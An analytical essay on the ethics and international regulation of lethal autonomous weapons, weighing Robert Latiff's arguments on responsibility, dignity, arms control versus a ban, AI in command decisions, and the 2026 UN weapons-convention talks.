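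Operators could also set the weapon to fire only when the target is almost certainly a combatant. This would spare more children and let more combatants escape, some of whom would go on to kill people. Schmitt accepts that the acceptable level of doubt depends on the situation, and says that people would have to set it. Whoever sets it therefore makes a moral decision about children in general, perhaps months before the weapon is used.

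One of the 45 might be a 12-year-old boy carrying a length of pipe at dusk. If a soldier shoots him, the soldier made the decision. Under Schmitt's legal test, the soldier is to blame if a reasonable attacker would have hesitated. Otherwise, the boy's death is a terrible mistake for which nobody may be to blame, even though a person was in full control. Either way, his family is owed an honest investigation and, I would say, compensation. They may also hear from the soldier, who can tell them what he saw and feel remorse.

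With a supervised weapon, the software picks out the boy and an operator has a chance to stop the attack. The operator's share in the decision depends on the time available. Schwarz and Renic describe an American targeting system in which people can approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, and an operator with only a veto may have less time. The operator is the easiest person to blame. Filler warns that senior leaders can plead ignorance and let those below them be held accountable, when the fault may lie with whoever set the pace. The family is also owed an answer about whether the operator had a real chance to notice the pipe.

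If an autonomous weapon kills the boy, no person decided to kill him in particular. Engineers chose what the software would look for, and a commander chose the street and the hour. If the commander knew that the weapon could not recognise children, he is to blame. If everyone tested it carefully and acted reasonably, perhaps nobody is to blame, as with the soldier's honest mistake. The family can still receive compensation and an investigation, and the weapon's records may be more reliable than a soldier's memory. But there is no person who looked at their son and can answer for what he saw. That loss is real, but narrower than the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests.

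The figure might also be both a child and a combatant. A 12-year-old firing a rifle may be a lawful target, so a weapon with perfect sensors could attack him without making a mistake. A soldier might hold his fire. The argument from agency is strongest in this case, but programmers could forbid the weapon to attack anyone who looks like a child, and that might save more children than soldiers' mercy does. As McCloskey noted, though, the enemy could get around this rule by wearing masks.

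### The exception for Iron Dome and Phalanx

McCloskey makes an exception for defensive weapons that must react faster than people can, which covers Phalanx and Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. He also gives a moral reason for the exception, that "we have a fundamental right to self-defense". But shooting down a rocket doesn't require an exception, because nobody is inside it.

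But he also says that these systems would respond to crewed fighter jets and "make the kill decision without human intervention". Self-defence explains why a ship's crew may kill the pilot, but not why a machine may make that choice, if letting a machine choose turns a man into a thing. The pilot's intrinsic worth is the same whether he is attacking or defending. So either using Phalanx is also wrong, or survival can outweigh the ultimate indignity.

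The second answer is the sensible one, but it weakens McCloskey's argument. If survival can outweigh dignity, armies will use the same reasoning to justify attack weapons, especially if future battles are as fast as he predicts. Deptula already cites Phalanx and Iron Dome as evidence that autonomous weapons work. The Pentagon's 2012 rule barred supervised defensive weapons from selecting humans as targets. That rule fits an argument from dignity better than McCloskey's distinction between attack and defence does, although a piloted jet is a difficult case for both.

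The exception fits the argument from agency fairly well. Horowitz explains that the operator of a close-in defence gun like Phalanx switches on the automatic mode when there are too many threats to handle by hand, and can switch it off again. The operator knows roughly what the gun will shoot at and why, so there is little left for the machine to decide.

### Democracy and impersonal killing

The political argument is the most ambitious and has the least support. Latiff and McCloskey recall the 20th-century ideologies that treated citizens as "human fuel and fodder", and McCloskey fears that people who accept killing by software will become indifferent to workers who lose their jobs to it. Neither explains how a weapon used on foreign enemies would weaken rights at home. Democracies have survived artillery and the bombing of cities, which also did not treat victims as individuals. Baker also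 doubts the argument's foundations. He describes the laws of war as a pragmatic effort to reduce suffering, and notes that "human dignity" became prominent as a moral idea only with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. McCloskey can reply that the American Declaration of Independence asserts equal worth without using the word "dignity".

*Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) compares autonomous weapons with colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide, in which the killers sorted people into categories and spread responsibility so widely that few felt it. The comparison is disturbing, but people committed those crimes, and their moral agency did not stop them. Human Rights Watch had a more concrete worry, that a dictator with robots need not fear that his troops will refuse to fire on their own people. Schmitt answered that emotions also lead soldiers to commit atrocities, which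 is true but does not address the worry about refusal.

In his book *Future War* (2017), Latiff worries more about what impersonal killing does to those who fight. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly by the Air Force captain Sean Thompson, Latiff argues that soldiers who no longer fear death may behave less ethically and that leaders may go to war more readily. Latiff also repeats the line about death by algorithm in the book. MercatorNet quotes an article in which he calls war "a deeply human activity" because of feelings such as fear, guilt and empathy. It also retells his story of an army chaplain who thought just war theory gave soldiers an "emotional structure" that limited the damage to their souls.

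Distance alone does not seem to make killing impersonal. Horowitz cites research finding that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress at similar rates to pilots in the cockpit. This finding supports Latiff in one respect, since it suggests that what matters is whether a person makes the decision, however far away.

*Future War* also argues that the United States should keep its ethical standards even if its adversaries do not, partly to persuade them by example. Deptula thinks that giving up autonomous weapons unilaterally would invite defeat by countries with very different values. Persuasion does seem unlikely to work, and Latiff later wrote that Russia seemed willing to use any type of weapon without regard to moral issues. But a country can have reasons to keep a standard even if no one copies it. Deptula's objection matters most if autonomy would decide who wins. In that case, Latiff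 would have to say how much risk of defeat the standard is worth.

### What greater accuracy would change

If a sensor never mistook a child for a combatant, the article's technical answer to Schmitt would no longer hold. Most of Latiff's doubts about trust would no longer apply either, and the responsibility gap would matter less because there would be fewer wrongful deaths to answer for. The argument from agency would still hold, since an accurate machine still cannot decide to show mercy. The argument from dignity would also hold as far as it rests on agency. The political worry about obedient robot armies might even grow, because accurate robots would be more useful to a dictator.

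These arguments would then have to be weighed against the lives that accurate weapons saved. Leveringhaus allows for that trade-off. Latiff and McCloskey called death by algorithm the ultimate indignity, which makes the trade-off hard for them to accept, although McCloskey had already accepted it for a ship under attack.

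## What Latiff proposes, and his later concern with AI in command

Latiff opposes lethal autonomy but also opposes a treaty banning it. In 2013 he and McCloskey left the choice of remedy open, although Sharkey took their call for limits on research and deployment as support for a ban.

DARPA asked the National Research Council and the National Academy of Engineering, which advise the US government, to study the ethical, legal and social issues raised by technologies with military uses. Latiff served on the committee, whose report, *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security*, came out in 2014. As McCloskey describes it, the report offered a framework for starting a national discussion. It listed weapons that already worked autonomously, such as Iron Dome, and others that easily could, including a robot with a grenade launcher, and it raised the question of whether such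 weapons could comply with international law. This was useful groundwork, but it fell well short of setting limits on deployment.

McCloskey used the study to make a point about when to regulate new technology. Before a technology exists, nobody knows enough about its risks to regulate it sensibly, and once it is everywhere, regulation comes too late. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is usually called the Collingridge dilemma. McCloskey thought lethal autonomy was a rare exception because the risks were already clear and no army had deployed it. He wanted the United States to gain a large enough technological lead to push other countries into international conventions. But a country that races ahead in order to negotiate gives its rivals a reason to race too. Latiff himself later wrote that American investment in new weapons frequently prompts other countries to invest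 in them.

### Why Latiff called a ban "the wrong approach"

In the 2017 interview, Harshaw suggested that the campaign for a ban was "do-gooder nonsense". Latiff disagreed, saying that he was "very much against lethal autonomy" and that the campaigners, who had once contacted him, had the right intention but the wrong approach. He thought that bans never worked, that developed countries wouldn't join one, and that forbidden research would go underground, where nobody could police it.

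Latiff preferred arms control. He said the United States, Russia and China were going to develop these weapons regardless, so they should agree to limit what they did, allow some form of verification and try to stop the technology from spreading. He expected North Korea and the Islamic State to get hold of some of it anyway.

Harshaw then pointed out that nuclear weapons need a large industry and materials that are hard to hide, while AI is easy to develop in secret. Latiff admitted that he had no "pithy answers" and did not know what a verification scheme would look like. He suggested visits to laboratories, and noted that the Americans and Russians already flew over each other's territory and inspected each other's satellites. The flights, which the Open Skies Treaty allowed, have since ended. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

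Even willing governments would find verification hard. The same drone may wait for a command or attack by itself, depending on its software, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Hardware gives some clues, such as the missing antenna on the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. But a drone with an antenna can be just as autonomous, and an army expecting inspections could add an antenna cheaply.

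Latiff never explained why governments that would refuse a ban would open their laboratories to rivals. Countries would give up less under limits than under a ban, but inspections would require them to reveal more, and armies guard their software closely. He was also wrong to think a ban would necessarily be harder to police. A single weapon is enough to prove that a country has violated a ban, whereas enforcing a limit of 500 requires someone to count the weapons.

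### The case for a ban

The claim that bans never work is too sweeping. In 1995 countries agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made them a standard weapon. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and blinding lasers have not become part of ordinary warfare. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a ban with inspections, so countries do not have to choose between the two. It has not prevented all chemical attacks, including Syria's. The example that best supports Latiff is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme.

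Armies gave up blinding lasers fairly easily because they had little need for them. Autonomous weapons are far more useful, especially where the enemy jams radio links, so the laser ban is encouraging but only a loose precedent.

Latiff's forecast that human control would fade gradually is another argument for a ban. An agreement that permits some autonomy is poorly suited to stopping this, because each small increase can look like a reasonable reading of the rules. The rule "A person must approve every attack on people" is easier to remember and harder to reinterpret, and engineers and officers would know when someone was asking them to break it. But it would not guarantee that the person had time to think, since an operator who approved every attack in six seconds would still satisfy it.

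Latiff's position is still coherent, because someone can think an act is wrong and also think that a treaty against it would fail. He seems to have wanted something close to a prohibition in US policy. He told Harshaw that it "was good" to require a person in every loop, as he mistakenly thought the Pentagon did. He complained about the lack of implementing guidance, and also that a recent report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had made no recommendations on lethal autonomy. He called the whole approach "head-in-the-sand".

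### Did he retreat?

Latiff returned to the question of a ban in the philosophy journal *Existenz*, where he answered critics of his second book, *Future Peace*. The issue is dated spring 2022, but his reply discusses the war in Gaza, so the exchange is later than that. One critic, the philosopher Gregory Reichberg, asked whether the international community should simply ban AI in weapons. Latiff answered that a ban would be "neither feasible nor advisable". He wrote that such weapons were useful in combat and had a role in the right circumstances and under proper command and control.

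This is compatible with Latiff's position in 2013, even if it sounds like a retreat. Reichberg had asked about a much broader category than lethal autonomy. AI can help a missile to steer, a radio to resist jamming or a gunner to recognise a tank, while a person approves every attack. Latiff could accept all of that and still object to a machine choosing whom to kill. He was also not abandoning an earlier demand for a ban, because he and McCloskey had not clearly made one.

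His reasoning did change, though. In 2013 he and McCloskey treated lethal autonomy as wrong whatever its advantages. In *Existenz* he writes that whether the risks of military AI outweigh the benefits depends on the application, and he names none that should be off limits, although Reichberg's question gave him a good opportunity to. Nothing in the essay suggests that he had once called death by algorithm the ultimate indignity. These differences aren't enough to show that he had changed his mind.

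His proposals had also become more practical. He asked for strict requirements in regulations, contracts and military operations, covering AI from research through testing to deployment. He explained that contractors do most of the Pentagon's research, so principles are meaningless unless they are written into contracts. The United States could impose such requirements alone, without Russia's agreement or laboratory inspections.

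The weakness is that a government can relax its own rules whenever it likes. Latiff imagined the Pentagon using contracts to restrain its suppliers, but in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon rejected limits that the supplier wanted. He also praised European rules on AI as "specific and enforceable". If he meant the European Union's AI Act, it is a poor model for weapons because it exempts military systems.

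### *Future Peace* and the speed of command

Latiff wrote *Future Peace* between 2018 and 2020 and published it in 2022. It is mostly about why countries go to war so often, whereas his first book was mostly about how armies fight. He told his publisher, in Notre Dame Press' *The Fight for More Ethical Technology in "Future Peace"*, that people were paying too little attention to technology's role in leaders' motives for using force. His argument now centres on command networks and decision support systems rather than robots that choose their own targets. Decision support systems are software that analyses data and recommends actions to commanders, who still formally make the decisions.

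Modern forces connect their sensors, headquarters and weapons. In his summary for *Existenz*, Latiff says that such complex, highly connected systems lend themselves to mistakes and rapid escalation. They also collect far more drone video and other data than analysts can review, so armies turn to AI to sort it. He accepts that this is a logical first use of the technology. But AI trained on large datasets may have learned from biased or sparse examples, and an enemy can deceive it.

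Speed makes errors harder to catch. The Pentagon wants AI to give it "decision advantage", and every minute one side saves leaves the other a minute less to respond. Cyberattacks can spread too fast, and in ways too complicated, for any person to follow. A commander who distrusts a recommendation may therefore have no time to check it.

Latiff thinks many leaders understand little about the technology and are too easily impressed by it. Large arsenals also tempt leaders to use them. He recalls that an interviewer asked Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, whether anyone had seriously discussed not using it. Oppenheimer reportedly replied that "the decision was implicit in the project".

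These things could combine. Suppose two rival navies are exercising near each other, each with software that estimates the other's intentions. The first navy's system detects refuelling aircraft on the move, puts the chance of an attack at 40 percent and recommends spreading out the ships and readying the missiles. An admiral agrees because this looks like a sensible precaution. The second navy's system detects the missiles being readied and raises its own estimate to 80 percent. It recommends striking first, and the president has ten minutes to decide.

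A person has approved every step so far, and no weapon has selected a target by itself. But the president may not know that the missiles were a response to his own aircraft, and he has only ten minutes to find out. A ban on lethal autonomy would not help him, but more time, a telephone line to the other side and an adviser willing to question the 80 percent figure might.

In this period, Latiff wants a public debate about military AI, arms control talks, and scientists who hold back from risky work until they have developed ways to make it safe, as he says they have done before. He would also bring back conscription, with no exceptions, to give the public more reason to care about war, though he admits this is highly unlikely unless someone attacks the United States directly. Another critic, Patrick Bratton, asked whether it would be enough for the United States to follow all of Latiff's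 advice. Latiff replied that this would not make the world peaceful, but that other countries often follow America's lead.

### Lucas's objection

George Lucas (2024), a military ethicist at the US Naval Academy, argues in *From Future War to Future Peace* that the link between technology and the frequency of war is conjecture. He says that wars have political and economic causes, and that technology affects how destructive they are and who wins. According to Lucas, nobody has fought a war because somebody had invented the drone or the precision-guided bomb. He adds that nuclear weapons may even have prevented a third world war, although conflict then took other forms, such as proxy wars and insurgencies.

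Latiff conceded that wars are fought for political reasons. He doubted that he had ever explicitly said that technology causes more of them, but wrote that if he had, "I have sent the wrong message". He claimed more narrowly that an unquestioning belief in new weapons contributes to leaders' decisions to fight, and admitted that this too is hard to prove.

His main example is Vladimir Putin, who boasted of new missiles that would supposedly make Russia unstoppable and later invaded Ukraine. Latiff places the boasts in the months before the invasion, but Putin had unveiled most of these weapons in March 2018, almost four years earlier. The weapons may still have made him overconfident, but so may his low opinion of the Ukrainian army.

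Latiff's concession is also only partial, because elsewhere in the same reply he says he still believes that conflict becomes more likely as it becomes cheaper. If drones let countries fight wars with less money or fewer soldiers' deaths, then on his view technology does make war more frequent. Latiff also thinks that technology and an all-volunteer force shield the public from the consequences of their leaders' policies, which is another way technology could make wars easier to start. Lucas goes too far in the other direction when he says that new inventions have no effect at all on how often wars occur, which is just as hard to prove.

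The two men largely agree about AI. Lucas accepts that growing reliance on it increases the risk of accidents and political misperceptions, and calls this a "clear and present danger". He mentions Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel discussed in Latiff's book, who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Because the world cannot count on having someone like Petrov every time, Lucas wants a rigorous system for testing AI weapons throughout their working lives, to look for weaknesses and establish who is responsible for fixing them. Latiff supports this "wholeheartedly".

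Testing would deal with part of the problem. Engineers can measure how often a system mistakes a tractor for a tank, but testing how two rival systems will affect each other in a crisis is much harder, because neither side will share its software with the other.

### AI and nuclear weapons

Latiff now sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the group that sets the Doomsday Clock. In 2025 he was among the experts WIRED interviewed about AI and nuclear weapons. According to PC Gamer's summary of the article, he said that AI is "like electricity" and is "going to find its way into everything". This is a prediction rather than an endorsement, and it resembles his 2017 remark that autonomy would sneak up on people. It also suggests why he prefers rules about particular uses, since a government can still decide what AI must never do on its own, even if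 it can't keep AI out of its missile bases.

Governments have come closer to agreeing on such a rule for nuclear weapons than for drones. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. It calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because countries have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold anyone accountable. Keeping a person in the loop would not have helped in 1983 if Petrov had believed the computer.

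Latiff has kept speaking on these subjects. The programme for the University of Colorado Boulder's *78th Annual Conference on World Affairs* (2026) listed him on panels about new defence technology, the harms and benefits of AI, and the military presence in American cities, on 15 and 16 April.

### The UN talks after Geneva

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, and one of the protocols bans blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

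In 2023, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That same month, nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

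The members then met in Geneva for a review conference that opened on 16 November 2026. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move toward a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". This goal is more flexible than the complete ban Latiff had rejected, since it would forbid some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. Midway through the week, 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

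Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. At two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still directed members to "negotiate" an agreement with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

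The members now have until 2028 to work out an agreement, but they have not settled its legal status. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners were disappointed. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that the talks should work out which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones countries could regulate.

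Latiff was right that the leading military powers would resist a ban, but his own alternative, verified arms control, has done no better. It would require Russia to negotiate and then admit inspectors, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" even after the draft had stopped promising a binding treaty.

Løvold concludes that countries serious about the issue will have to go elsewhere. One possibility is the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. This year 163 countries backed a resolution on autonomous weapons there, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Another possibility is a treaty among willing countries, like the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines. Most of the world joined that treaty, including Britain, France and Germany, so Latiff was too pessimistic about developed countries in general. But the United States,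 Russia and China stayed out, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have recently left.
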